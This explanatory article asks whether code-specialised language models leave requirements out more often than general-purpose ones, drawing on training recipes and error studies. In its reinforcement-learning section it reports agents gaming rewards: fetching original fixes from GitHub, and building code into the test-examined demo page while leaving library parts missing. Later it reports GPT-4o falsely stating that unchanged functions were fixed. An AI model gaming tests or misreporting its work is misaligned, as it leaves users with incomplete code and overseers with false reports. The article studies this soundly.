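# Valid but incomplete code from language models, and whether code-specialised models fail differently from general-purpose ones

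## What counts as correct and complete code, and which models are code-specialised

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write code from a programmer's description, in ordinary language, of what the software should do. Often the code runs and its output seems sensible, but part of what the programmer asked for may still be missing. For example, if a request has five conditions, the model may write a function that handles only three of them, and no crash alerts the programmer to the omission.

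Some of these models are general-purpose, meaning that their developers trained and released them for all kinds of tasks, including coding. Others are code-specialised, meaning that their developers gave them extra training mainly on code and sell or release them for coding. Studies disagree about whether code-specialised models leave things out more often. They may do so because they have learned what code looks like better than what people want from it, but the opposite is also plausible. Any comparison depends on what "incomplete" means and which models belong in each group.

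### Five levels of correctness

Take a small task. A programmer wants a Python function, `top_scores`, that receives a list of whole-number scores and a number n. There are five requirements:

1. Return the n highest scores.
2. Put them in descending order.
3. List each score only once, however often it occurs.
4. Ignore negative scores.
5. Raise an error if n is less than 1.

The programmer also supplies one test: given 70, 90 and 80, with n = 2, the function must return 90 and 80. A model answers with this:

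```python
def top_scores(scores: list[int], n: int) -> list[int]:
    """Return the n highest scores."""
    return sorted(set(scores), reverse=True)[:n]
```

`set` removes duplicates, `sorted` puts the highest score first, and `[:n]` keeps the first n, which covers requirements 1 to 3. The code doesn't handle negative scores or a bad value of n. Given 5 and −3 with n = 2, the function returns both numbers. With n = −1, the slice becomes `[:-1]`, which selects everything except the last item, so the caller gets a plausible list instead of the error the programmer wanted.

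Whether this function is "correct" depends on the level at which one asks.

| Level | What it requires | What a machine can settle | The example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic correctness | The code obeys the grammar of its language, so a parser accepts it | Always | Passes |
| Name and type checks | Every name refers to something, and values fit their declared types | Always, by the checker's own rules | Passes |
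| Executability | The code compiles or loads and runs without crashing, whatever it computes | Any run that finishes, but not all possible runs | Runs |
| Functional correctness | The code gives the required output on the inputs that someone checks, usually with tests | The tests that exist, within a time limit | Passes its one test |
| Semantic completeness | The code carries out every requirement, including those no test checks | Not in general | Meets three of five |

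Parsing a language such as Python is decidable, meaning that a procedure can take any text, always stop, and correctly determine whether the text is a grammatical program. Type checkers also always stop, because their designers limited them to rules that a tool can apply without running the program. This limit makes their results approximate. A checker may reject a program because of a faulty line that would never execute, and in Python, where type declarations are optional, it may accept a program that later crashes.

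Beyond that point, better tools cannot fully solve the problem. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem states that no program can correctly decide a non-trivial property for all programs.

Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any function meets all five requirements. For any program P and input x, we could write a new function that first runs P on x, discards the result, and then computes the top scores correctly. If P eventually stops, the new function meets all five requirements. If P runs forever, the function never returns anything and fails. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether P stops on x. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this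 for every P and x, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that works for every program, but people can still establish facts about a particular one. A reader can see in seconds that the three-line function never filters out negative scores. Programmers can also write code together with a formal proof of its correctness, or use a tool that errs in only one known direction. For functions this small, the practical obstacle is simply that requirement 4 exists only as an English sentence. Somebody has to turn it into a test or a formal rule before a machine can check it, and nobody did so here.

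### Omissions, wrong answers and stubs

Du, Wang and Wang (2025) rank errors similarly in *Position Paper*, with syntax errors at the bottom because they are easy to detect, followed by runtime failures, then errors of functional correctness and code quality. They take this ordering as a sign that language models learn surface patterns without understanding what programs do. That inference seems too strong, because compilers catch syntax errors easily whoever wrote the code, and the order may reflect only how hard each error is to find. Another drawback for studying completeness is that the scheme groups missing edge cases, incorrect arithmetic and unmet requirements together as functional errors, so counts based on it don't distinguish omissions from failed attempts.

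The version above contains an omission because it has no code for requirement 4. Suppose another model adds a filter but keeps only scores for which `s > 0`. That is a wrong answer, because the code addresses the requirement but drops zero along with the negatives. Given 70, 0 and −5 with n = 3, the correct output is 70 and 0. The version with the omission returns all three numbers, and the version with the bad filter returns only 70. A pass-or-fail record shows the same result for both, so someone has to look at the outputs or check the code against the list of requirements to tell them apart. Borderline cases leave room for judgement.

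A stub is a function with a valid signature (its name, inputs and declared output) whose body is empty, a placeholder or a fixed output. A stub whose body is just `raise NotImplementedError`, Python's usual marker for unfinished work, parses and passes a type checker but crashes when called. One whose body is `return [90, 80]` runs and even passes the programmer's test, without using the scores. Stubs are usually easier to find than other omissions because a short script can search a project for function bodies that only raise `NotImplementedError` or return a constant. A search like this would not find the missing filter in the three-line version, which looks like ordinary code.

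### How often a model fails, and in what way

Once errors have kinds, "model X is worse at finishing tasks" can mean two things. The failure rate is how often a model fails. The failure profile is how its failures divide among the kinds of error. Here are three invented models, each with 100 tasks:

| Model | Failed tasks | Omissions | Wrong answers | Crashes | Omissions as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
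| A | 40 | 12 | 22 | 6 | 30% |
| B | 40 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 50% |
| C | 20 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 50% |

Models A and B fail equally often but in different ways. Models B and C have the same mix of failure types, but C fails half as often. Comparing A with C causes confusion because the share of failures that are omissions and the number of omissions point in opposite directions. Half of C's failures are omissions, against under a third of A's, so one could fairly say that C is more prone to leaving things out. But on the same 100 tasks, C would produce 10 incomplete programs and A would produce 12.

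The share of failures that are omissions can also change when the number of omissions doesn't. If A's developer halves its wrong answers and crashes, the 12 omissions will be among 26 failures, and their share will rise from 30% to 46%. The count of omissions can also mislead. A program that crashes on loading may also omit two requirements, but a researcher who records only one fault per program will label it a crash. If the crash is fixed, the researcher will record an omission instead, so the count will rise although the model has left out nothing new. A claim that code-specialised models omit more therefore needs the number of omissions per task, their share of failures, and the rule for labelling a program with several faults.

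### How a model becomes code-specialised

Developers often build a code-specialised model from a general base model, which has learned only to continue text. They train it further, now mostly on source code, in a stage called continued pretraining or mid-training. The result is still a base model. It knows far more about code, but given a request, it may simply continue the text, perhaps with another request. The developers then apply instruction training, in which the model learns from examples of requests with good responses and becomes an instruct model.

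Developers then train many recent code models as agents using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. They give the model a project, let it read files, run commands and see the results over many steps, and reward attempts that succeed, typically those that pass tests. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that Alibaba's Qwen Team made by taking a general base model through versions of all these stages.

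The extra training can raise success rates substantially. *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reports the combined effect of mid-training and reinforcement learning on Inkling-Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines. The model's score rose from 0.9% to 20.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and from 3.2% to 24.0% on Cognition's own FrontierCode 2.0. These success rates don't show whether the remaining failures were omissions, wrong answers or something else.

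Code-specialised models go back to OpenAI's Codex in 2021. General models had turned out to be surprisingly good at code, so OpenAI deliberately trained one on it. OpenAI introduced HumanEval alongside Codex, and this set of short Python problems became the field's standard test. In 2023, Meta made Code Llama by training its general model Llama 2 further on code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey by researchers from Alibaba, ByteDance and many other institutions, classes Code Llama, StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder and Alibaba's Qwen coders as specialists, and the GPT, Claude and Llama series as general. Over the period the survey covers, the best HumanEval scores rose from single digits to above 95%. The survey also reports that specialists do better on code benchmarks.

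That last judgement no longer holds for the strongest models. *Introducing SWE-2.1* (Cognition, 24 November 2026) compares the company's new code model with general-purpose models on five coding benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both scored higher than SWE-2.1 on all five. On FrontierCode 2.0, for instance, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.3 and SWE-2.1 scored 41.3.

### Which developers still release separate code models

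OpenAI has now ended its coding line twice. The company shut down the original Codex in 2023 in favour of general models and revived the name in May 2025 with codex-1, which it based on its reasoning model o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5*. The last of the new line was GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. A month later OpenAI put its coding ability into the general GPT-5.4. "There's no separate coding line anymore", OpenAI's Romain Huet wrote in April, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. (Codex remains the name of OpenAI's coding agent, which is software around a model and not a model itself.)

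The merger did little harm to measured coding ability. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the general model scored 57.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test built on real software projects, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 56.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the general model scored 75.1% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3%.

The French company Mistral has also largely merged its code models into general-purpose ones. Its Medium 3.5, which handles instruction following, reasoning and coding in one model, came out in the spring, as InfoQ's *Mistral Adds Remote Agents and Work Mode to Le Chat* (2026) reported in May. It replaced Devstral 2, a separate code model, in Mistral's own coding agent. In October Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, a single flagship model that also takes images, and advertised it as "Built for Coders". But that month Mistral still listed specialised code models in its catalogue,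 including Devstral 2 and Codestral, a fast model for completing code as a programmer types.

Alibaba's models are harder to classify. The company published the report on Qwen3-Coder-Next in March 2026 and has since made coding central to its general flagship models too. A September version of Qwen3.8-Max had further training for coding and office-style work, according to TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026). *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, reports that the company promoted Qwen4-Max on its coding scores in November.

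Several other companies released separate code models during 2026:

- Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, produced KAT-Coder-V2 in March. Its developers trained five experts, four for kinds of coding and web work and one for general ability, and merged them, as they explain in the KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026).
- Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, announced an open model for long software projects in June, in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* (2026). Moonshot built it on the earlier Kimi K2.6, according to Microsoft's *Kimi-K2.7-Code* (2026), a catalogue entry.
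- JetBrains, which makes programming tools, released an open model for coding agents in October, with an announcement in JetBrains' *Mellum2.1 Gets to Work* (2026).
- Cognition released SWE-2 in September and both SWE-2 Flash and SWE-2.1 in November.

It has become harder to say which models are code-specialised, though. Cognition made SWE-2 from Moonshot's Kimi K3, and acknowledged in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) that K3 had already been through extensive reinforcement learning for coding agents. Cognition's own training added 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks, far less than the later gain over Inkling-Small. Cognition also attributed much of SWE-2.1's improvement in coding to work on general intelligence and long tasks. So SWE-2 and Kimi K3 have both had a lot of code training, and SWE-2 has had somewhat more. Code Llama and Llama 2 make a cleaner comparison, but both date from 2023.

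## Why training on code could change how a model fails

Code training could make a model leave out more of a task in at least five ways. Researchers have tested some directly, others are still hypotheses, and several also apply to general-purpose models. The recipe for one recent code model shows where in training each could arise.

### How Alibaba trained Qwen3-Coder-Next

According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the Qwen Team mid-trained the base version of Qwen3-Next, a general model, on trillions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Most of the data was natural, including GitHub code in 370 programming languages, about 600 billion tokens of whole projects, and web pages on programming and mathematics. A smaller part was synthetic, such as records of an earlier Qwen coder working as an agent. The team trained the model both to predict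 the next token and to fill in a missing span using the code before and after it, a task called fill-in-the-middle.

The team then fine-tuned the model on instructions and used the result to train four experts: one for web development, one for the formats that different coding tools require, one for questions that need a single reply, and one for software projects. It used reinforcement learning to train the last two. Finally, the team trained the fine-tuned model to reproduce the abilities of all four experts, so that users run only one model.

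The team used only as much synthetic data as common tasks required. It warns that heavy use of such data can raise scores on the targeted tasks but over-specialise the model, making its responses less varied and the model less adaptable to other work. The team presents this as the reasoning behind its choice of data, not as a measured result.

### A missing condition adds little to the training loss

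During mid-training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a text. If it gave the actual next token probability p, the loss at that position is −ln p, which is near 0 when p is close to 1 and grows as p shrinks. Developers minimise the average loss over all tokens.

Suppose a training file contains a 200-token function, and 12 of those tokens form a guard clause, a check near the top that raises an error if n is less than 1. A model gives every correct token a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.105 each, except the `if` that opens the guard. At that point it puts most of the probability on the main code and only 0.1 on `if`, for a loss of 2.303. The other 11 tokens of the guard are easy to predict after `if`. The average loss is (199 × 0.105 + 2.303) / 200, or about 0.116. A model that also gave `if` a probability of 0.9 would average 0.105.

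The two losses look almost the same. But when the models sample from these probabilities to write the function, the first model starts the guard one time in ten and the second nine times in ten.

Several studies have found a similar gap between loss and correctness. In *Syntax Is Not Enough* (2025), small models trained to repair code reached a loss of 0.076 but produced no fixes that exactly matched the reference. This is a harsh standard, since a correct fix can be written differently. *CoRoVA* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between loss and exact matches when models complete code inside larger projects. Correctness often depends on a few tokens, and averaging over the whole output dilutes their effect. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) argues this about estimates of a model's uncertainty. *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation* (2026) puts the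 share of such critical tokens at 5.08% to 10.62% in four models.

None of these studies shows that averaging causes omissions, and there is a good argument that it shouldn't keep causing them as training continues. Training corrects a model most strongly where it was most wrong, so an `if` that the model thought unlikely produces a larger correction than the better-predicted tokens around it. The average loss is also lowest when the model's probabilities match the training texts, so a model that learned perfectly would write guards as often as programmers do in similar files. On this argument, missing guards would come from incomplete learning or from programmers leaving them out of the training code.

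General-purpose and code-specialised models both train on this loss, so we should expect omissions from both and no particular difference between them. If anything, more training on code should make the neglected tokens easier to predict.

### Unfinished files teach models to write stubs

Public code includes exercise sheets for students and functions that someone meant to finish later. A model that has learned to continue such files accurately will sometimes write a stub, because a stub usually comes next. If this explanation is right, models trained on more code should write more stubs.

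In *Solution or Skeleton*, Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested part of this on 24 open models. They gave each model the start of a HumanEval function and recorded whether the first line it wrote was a placeholder, such as the comment `# Your code here` or a bare `pass`. When one stub appeared above the task, the median model copied the stub's form on 93% to 98% of tasks, depending on the form. When a finished function appeared there instead, the median model wrote a placeholder on 3% of tasks. Even without a stub to copy, changing one word in a file path to make the file look like a course exercise raised the placeholder rate by a median of 16.6 percentage points.

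After one stub, the models wrote another about as often as programmers do. In a sample of GitHub code, the median model wrote a stub or left the body empty for 34.5% of functions that came after another stub, compared with 34.3% in the original code. This is a problem when the user wants working code. Where the original programmer had written a real body, a stub earlier in the file raised the rate of needless stubs from 0.5% to 7.1%.

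So models do produce unfinished code when the surrounding context is unfinished. That doesn't show that code specialisation makes the problem worse, and the one matched pair in the study suggests the opposite. Under the plain prompt, the general Qwen2.5-7B opened 19.5% of functions with a placeholder comment, compared with 9.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The training data don't fully explain these comments, since none of the 23,617 documented functions in the GitHub sample opened with one. The sample probably contains too few course templates, so the origin of `# Your code here` remains unknown.

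The behaviour disappeared when Zhang and colleagues let the three instruct models they tested in a chat format answer freely. But chat prompts don't always prevent stubs. In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) had four small code-specialised models write C++ functions from public requirements documents. More than a quarter of the functions were stubs, under a broad definition that included functions that only print a message. The study didn't include a general-purpose model, so it can't show whether specialisation affected that rate.

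Fill-in-the-middle training may add to the problem. Apart from any comments in the file, nothing states what the program is for, so the model learns to write code that fits the code before and after the gap. If the surrounding code includes a stub, the model may fit its own code to the stub. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B deferred the work on 27% to 49% of tasks when there was a stub below the gap, compared with 1.2% otherwise.

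It may also overlook a request. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* that such models treat a comment like `# filter out negative numbers` (also requirement 4 of `top_scores`) as background, because repositories contain few clear pairs of an instruction and the code that carries it out. They fine-tuned two code models to fill gaps in code, with the instruction in a separate section of the input. With the same instructions, the models' average pass rate rose from 87.8% to 94.7% on short functions and from 14.7% to 20.7% on code from real projects. Without instructions, they did about as well as before, so the gain came from better use of the request. This fits the proposed mechanism, but a failed test could result from a wrong answer as easily as from an omission.

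If this explanation is right, the excess of stubs and of missing code whose surroundings still join neatly should appear mainly when a model completes code in an editor, and much less when someone asks it for a program in a chat.

### Instruction following may stay weak or wear away

A model trained on trillions of tokens to continue files gets little practice in following requests. The Qwen Team acknowledges that instruction following may not emerge reliably during mid-training, because the data is mostly natural documents. The team mixed in a small amount of instruction data, partly to track performance on practical tasks early.

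*DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) attributes the model's poor results on SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports, to weaker instruction following than GPT-4 Turbo's. This is DeepSeek's own diagnosis, and the company didn't run an experiment to isolate the cause.

Further training can also erode an ability that a model already has. In *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024), an instruct version of Llama lost up to 5.7 points on instruction following after 100 million tokens of continued pretraining, and up to 10 after a billion. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes one narrow fine-tuning run that cut the average length of Qwen3-4B's answers from 1,721 characters to 572 on IFEval, a test of explicit instructions. Shorter answers can easily omit something the user asked for. Neither result is specific to training on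 code, though.

The closest evidence about code comes from Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They studied the continued pretraining that turned Qwen2.5 into Qwen2.5-Coder and found low to moderate forgetting on multiple-choice questions. When they read the errors, they found that the coder models followed constraints and formats less closely. For example, a coder model asked who was president of the US might answer and then continue into code. Adding a few examples to the prompt helped, which suggests that the models still had the ability but it was harder to elicit. These were base models, and later instruction training may restore much of what they lost.

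If the hypothesis is right, code-specialised models will do worst on prompts with many explicit rules, and their disadvantage will shrink when they are compared with general models that follow instructions equally well.

### The instruction-tuning tax

Instruction training has costs of its own. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, compared the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, and named the loss they found the instruction-tuning tax. One of their tests hides a single line of a short function and asks for it back. Another removes a method from a class and asks the model to write it from a description. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Coder, in percent:

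| Model size (parameters) | Missing line, base | Missing line, instruct | Class completion, base | Class completion, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 43.37 | 61.94 | 37.87 | 48.73 |
| 7 billion | 70.95 | 61.86 | 35.85 | 58.33 |
| 14 billion | 73.28 | 54.89 | 36.11 | 63.63 |
| 32 billion | 72.99 | 70.28 | 54.79 | 59.59 |

Instruction training improved class completion at every model size. On filling in missing lines, it lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score by more than 18 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's by less than 3, but raised the smallest model's. DeepSeek-Coder shows a different pattern, and its largest model fell from 64.26 to 11.02 on a harder fill-in-the-middle test. Some of these drops may reflect formatting problems in the output, since Chang and colleagues could not guarantee that their clean-up scripts caught them all.

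The researchers also sorted samples of 50 failures by hand. On missing lines, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's failures that involved extra or redundant code was 10% for the base version and 48% for the instruct version. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, it was 42% and 94%. These instruct models often failed by writing too much, the opposite of what users complain about. The researchers grouped incomplete code with wrong logic, so their counts can't show how the rate of omissions changed.

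The released versions may differ in ways that outsiders can't see, so the researchers also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on public instruction data themselves and tested 12 checkpoints. The drop in performance was much smaller here. The average fill-in-the-middle score was 66.10 for the base model and 64.61 across the second stage of training. The average completion score rose from 42.98 to 45.93 in the first stage and then fell to 44.11.

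This study covers only code-specialised models, so it can't show how they differ from general-purpose ones. It does show that two models with the same code training can fail very differently because of what their developers did afterwards.

### Reinforcement learning rewards what the tests check

A reward for passing tests does not directly measure untested requirements. With the single test for `top_scores`, the stub `return [90, 80]` would get the same reward as a complete function.

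The Qwen Team's recipe suggests one way for such gaps to arise. For the single-reply tasks, its models generated candidate tests, and the team kept those with the most agreement among independently generated solutions. If most of the solutions ignored negative scores, a correct test for requirement 4 would probably be discarded. This is an inference, and nobody has shown that it happened. The team did see its agents pursue the reward at the expense of the task in another way, by learning to retrieve the original fixes from GitHub, until it blocked the commands involved.

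In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) observed agents making this trade on a larger job. They asked GitHub's Copilot agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild a table component as a reusable library. Without access to the 222 tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In the 12 runs where the agents could run the tests, 11 passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those 12, at least one of four main parts of the library was missing or unused, because the agent had put the working code directly in the demonstration page that the tests examined. One run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

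Both models are general-purpose, so this behaviour is not unique to code-specialised models. The experiment didn't vary how the models were trained, so it can't show that reinforcement learning causes the behaviour.

Two training experiments suggest that test rewards can reduce omissions. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained an NVIDIA model on software tasks and gave a reward only if every hidden test passed. The original model had often dropped a requirement or run checks that missed its mistake. The trained one wrote its own test or scratch files more often, and its score on SWE-bench Pro V2 rose from 86.9% to 92.1%. (Both researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks.)

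*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) gives an example from a task that required default values in both named and anonymous functions. The untrained model handled and tested only the anonymous form. After reinforcement learning with a hidden grader, the model started with the named example from the specification, then looked for cases that might prove its reading wrong. A model that can't see the tests can best predict what they contain from the request.

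The effect therefore probably depends on the tests used in training. A model trained against thorough, hidden tests should learn to cover the whole request, but if the tests are thin or visible, it should learn to stop once they pass. Developers now train flagship general-purpose models against tests too, so the quality of the tests may matter more than whether a model is sold for coding.

### Agents trained in one harness may struggle in another

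An agent works inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, sets the format of its commands and runs it step by step. A model trained mostly in one harness may learn that harness's conventions as well as how to code. In a different harness, it might issue commands that the software can't parse, or stop before submitting any work. Both failures would look to a user like an unfinished task.

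The Qwen Team found that more mid-training on records from one harness steadily improved results in that harness but had limited benefit in others. Training on records from OpenHands, a harness highly specialised for software projects, transferred poorly to SWE-agent, while training on SWE-agent records transferred moderately well to OpenHands.

Other groups report similar partial transfer:

- In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), training in one harness raised a model's score by 13.5 points there and by 3.3 and 4.6 points in two unfamiliar ones. Training in all three gave the best results in each.
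- In *SKT* (2026), training on records from a different harness kept between 49.1% and 58.1% of the gain that matching records gave.
- Mehta and Chen measured a gain of 6.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the harness they had used for training, and 1.6 in another. The smaller figure is within the range of chance.

*DCAS* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, that planning habits learned in one harness carried over to harnesses that were new to the model. Broad skills such as planning may transfer better than command formats do.

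*CoTrace* (2026) gives some idea of how much of this shows up as incomplete work. One fine-tuned model solved 24.7% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite in a minimal harness, and 35.0% in a harness developed alongside it. The number of runs that ended without any code change fell from 155 to 64. Someone who tested the model only in the minimal harness would have concluded that it abandoned about half its tasks.

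If this mechanism is right, a code-specialised agent's work will look much less complete in an unfamiliar harness than in a familiar one. Developers can reduce the problem by training on a wider range of command formats. When the Qwen Team did this with the amount of data fixed, scores on SWE-bench Verified went up.

### Size, age and prompts as a rival explanation

Any difference in how code models and general models fail may have little to do with specialisation. The two usually also differ in size, release date, prompt format and instruction training, and each of these can change how a model fails.

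Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had a lower placeholder rate than Qwen2.5-7B, the general model of the same generation, but a higher rate than the newer general model Qwen3-8B, which had a rate of 4.3%. A researcher could therefore conclude that code specialisation helps or hurts, depending on which general model they chose for the comparison. Model size also matters. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B had a rate of 34.8%, and the gap between it and the 7B code model is wider than the gap between the code and general models at 7 billion parameters.

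General models also struggle with some prompt formats. The Qwen Team tested whether models could produce correctly formatted commands for five coding tools. GPT-5.2 succeeded 84.0% of the time with one tool and 14.0% with another, while GLM-4.7 scored 100% with one and zero with another. The code-specialised Qwen3-Coder-Next was among the steadiest, scoring between 83% and 98%, although DeepSeek-V3.2, a general model, had a slightly higher average.

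A fair test would take two copies of one base model, give one extra code training, then give both the same instruction training and evaluate them in the same harness. Qwen3-Coder-Next and its general-purpose counterpart come fairly close to this. They share a base model and score similarly on general knowledge, but their later training differed. If the rival explanation is right, differences in completeness should mostly disappear as the models being compared are more closely matched.

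This is only partly a rival explanation, because developers now use reinforcement learning on tests and practice in particular harnesses when they make a code model. If those stages cause omissions, users will still find that the code model leaves things out, but the remedy would be better tests and more varied harnesses rather than less training on code.

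## Counting the errors in code written in one attempt

If code training makes models leave more out, this should show when researchers give several models one attempt at the same tasks and sort the failures by kind. In one such study, a code-specialised model made almost no syntax errors but often produced no usable code, which seems to fit. In a much larger study, a code-specialised model failed less often than its general counterpart, and in much the same ways.

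### Few syntax errors, many empty outputs

In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) took 212 commits, or changes, that programmers had made to eight open-source C projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. Of these, 187 fixed bugs and 25 added small features. Each altered a single function, and the median length was 4 lines for a fix and 15 for a feature. The researchers gave each model the whole file, the function's name and the programmer's description of the change, then inserted the model's answer into the project. Each model had one attempt at each change.

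The researchers tested GPT-4o on OpenAI's servers and two smaller models on a laptop: the general-purpose Ministral3, with 14 billion parameters, and the code-specialised Qwen3-Coder, with 30 billion. They checked the answers with a static analyser, which looks for faults in code without running it. Two doctoral students then compared the answers with the programmers' versions and traced what the code did on relevant inputs.

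| | GPT-4o | Ministral3 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Static analysis** | | | |
| Syntax or semantic issues | 40 | 45 | 1 |
| Undeclared names | 31 | 50 | 20 |
| Empty or partial outputs | 0 | 7 | 44 |
| **Manual inspection** | | | |
| Patches judged | 212 | 199 | 198 |
| Correct | 69 (33%) | 34 (17%) | 48 (24%) |
| Partial fix | 14 (7%) | 7 (4%) | 9 (5%) |
| Empty patch | 15 (7%) | 26 (13%) | 47 (24%) |
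| Wrong solution | 76 (36%) | 105 (53%) | 76 (38%) |
| Other failures | 38 (18%) | 27 (14%) | 18 (9%) |

The analyser's counts invite a simple reading, that code training taught Qwen3-Coder to write clean code but not to finish the job. Chong and colleagues point out a problem with the first half of this: missing code can't contain errors, so the 44 empty or partial outputs lowered the model's other counts. But that explains only part of the gap. At GPT-4o's rate, the other 154 outputs would have had about 29 syntax or semantic issues. (The study's categories for Qwen3-Coder add up to 86 issues, although it gives a total of 97. Even if all 11 unlisted issues were of this kind, the model would have only 12.)

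In the manual inspection, an empty patch means that the model returned the code unchanged, so this category overlaps with the analyser's but is not identical to it. GPT-4o had 15 empty patches but no empty or partial outputs. In one case it returned three functions unchanged, with a confident statement that they were fixed. Qwen3-Coder had 47 empty patches, nearly a quarter of its answers.

The clearest omissions are partial fixes, in which a bug needs changes in several places and the model makes only some of them. For example, a memory leak in the library libhl needed two added calls, and GPT-4o wrote one. Qwen3-Coder did no worse than GPT-4o on this measure, with 9 partial fixes among the 151 answers in which it changed the code, compared with 14 among 197 for GPT-4o. Qwen3-Coder stood out for leaving the code unchanged, which is a different failure from writing an incomplete fix.

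Tests missed many of these errors. GPT-4o's code passed the tests for all 56 FFmpeg commits that had a test suite, but the inspectors accepted only 10 of its 75 FFmpeg patches. Programmers often fix a bug without adding a test, and a function that the model returns unchanged will usually pass the old tests.

### Hardware, file length and the choice of models

The study's setup could have produced the empty outputs even if code training had no effect. The laptop had 36 GB of memory, but a model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 GB at the usual 16 bits per parameter, so the researchers must have run Qwen3-Coder in a compressed form. A long prompt needs memory as well. The laptop couldn't process 14 of the 22 wolfSSL commits, whose files were longer than 13,000 lines. On the other eight, the model returned the code unchanged seven times. If the software shortened long files or cut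 off answers to save memory, that could explain these results.

The memory limit inflates another figure that makes Qwen3-Coder look unreliable. The researchers could not compile or test its code for 59 of the 157 commits that had a test suite, compared with 40 for Ministral3 and 14 for GPT-4o. But 17 of the 157 commits belong to wolfSSL, and the model wrote code for only eight wolfSSL commits in total. So in at least nine of the 59 cases, the laptop had produced no code to compile.

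All three models failed on files that were longer, on average, than those they succeeded on. Qwen3-Coder's successes averaged 551 lines and its failures 8,049. For GPT-4o the averages were 1,317 and 4,972, and for Ministral3 they were 691 and 4,340. FFmpeg and wolfSSL, which have some very long files, account for 33 of Qwen3-Coder's 44 empty or partial outputs.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though. Seven of the 44 came from libhl, where no file was longer than 741 lines. None came from the five commits to the parser generator packcc, whose files were 3,833 to 5,442 lines long.

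The three models also come from different companies, differ in size and came out at different times: GPT-4o in 2024, Qwen3-Coder in July 2025 and Ministral3 in December 2025. The empty outputs could have come from Qwen3-Coder's code training, from something else about the model or from the laptop. Identifying the cause would require comparing it with a general Qwen3 model of the same size, on a server with enough memory for both.

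### Fewer errors, but a similar mix

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, made a better-matched comparison on a much larger scale. They collected 86,726 failed programs, of which 52,669 did not compile and 34,057 crashed when run. Seven models had written the programs in C++, Java, C and Rust for 1,651 programming-contest problems. Some were repeat attempts after an error message. GPT-4.1-mini classified the errors. On 600 examples that two experts had labelled by hand, it matched the experts exactly 81% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the type of error.

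Two of the seven models were Qwen2.5-14B, which is general-purpose, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, its code-specialised counterpart of the same size:

| | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|
| **C++ compile errors** | 2,486 | 970 |
| Missing import | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| Incompatible types | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Undeclared function | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Undeclared variable | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| **Java runtime errors** | 924 | 548 |
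| Index out of bounds | 49.8% | 45.3% |
| Incorrect input processing | 26.9% | 27.7% |
| Recursion error | 9.2% | 11.5% |

The code model had 61% fewer compile errors in C++ and 41% fewer runtime errors in Java, but the mix of errors hardly changed. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that code training mainly makes errors rarer without changing what kind they are.

This is good evidence about errors that a compiler or a crash reveals, but weak evidence about omissions. The researchers excluded programs that ran and gave the wrong output, which is what usually happens when a model forgets a condition. They had a category for functions with an empty body, but their tables omit it because it never exceeded 3%. Many empty functions compile and run without crashing, so they would never have entered the collection. The researchers also describe missing imports as a sign of incomplete programs, but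 a missing import differs from an unmet requirement because the compiler reports it at once.

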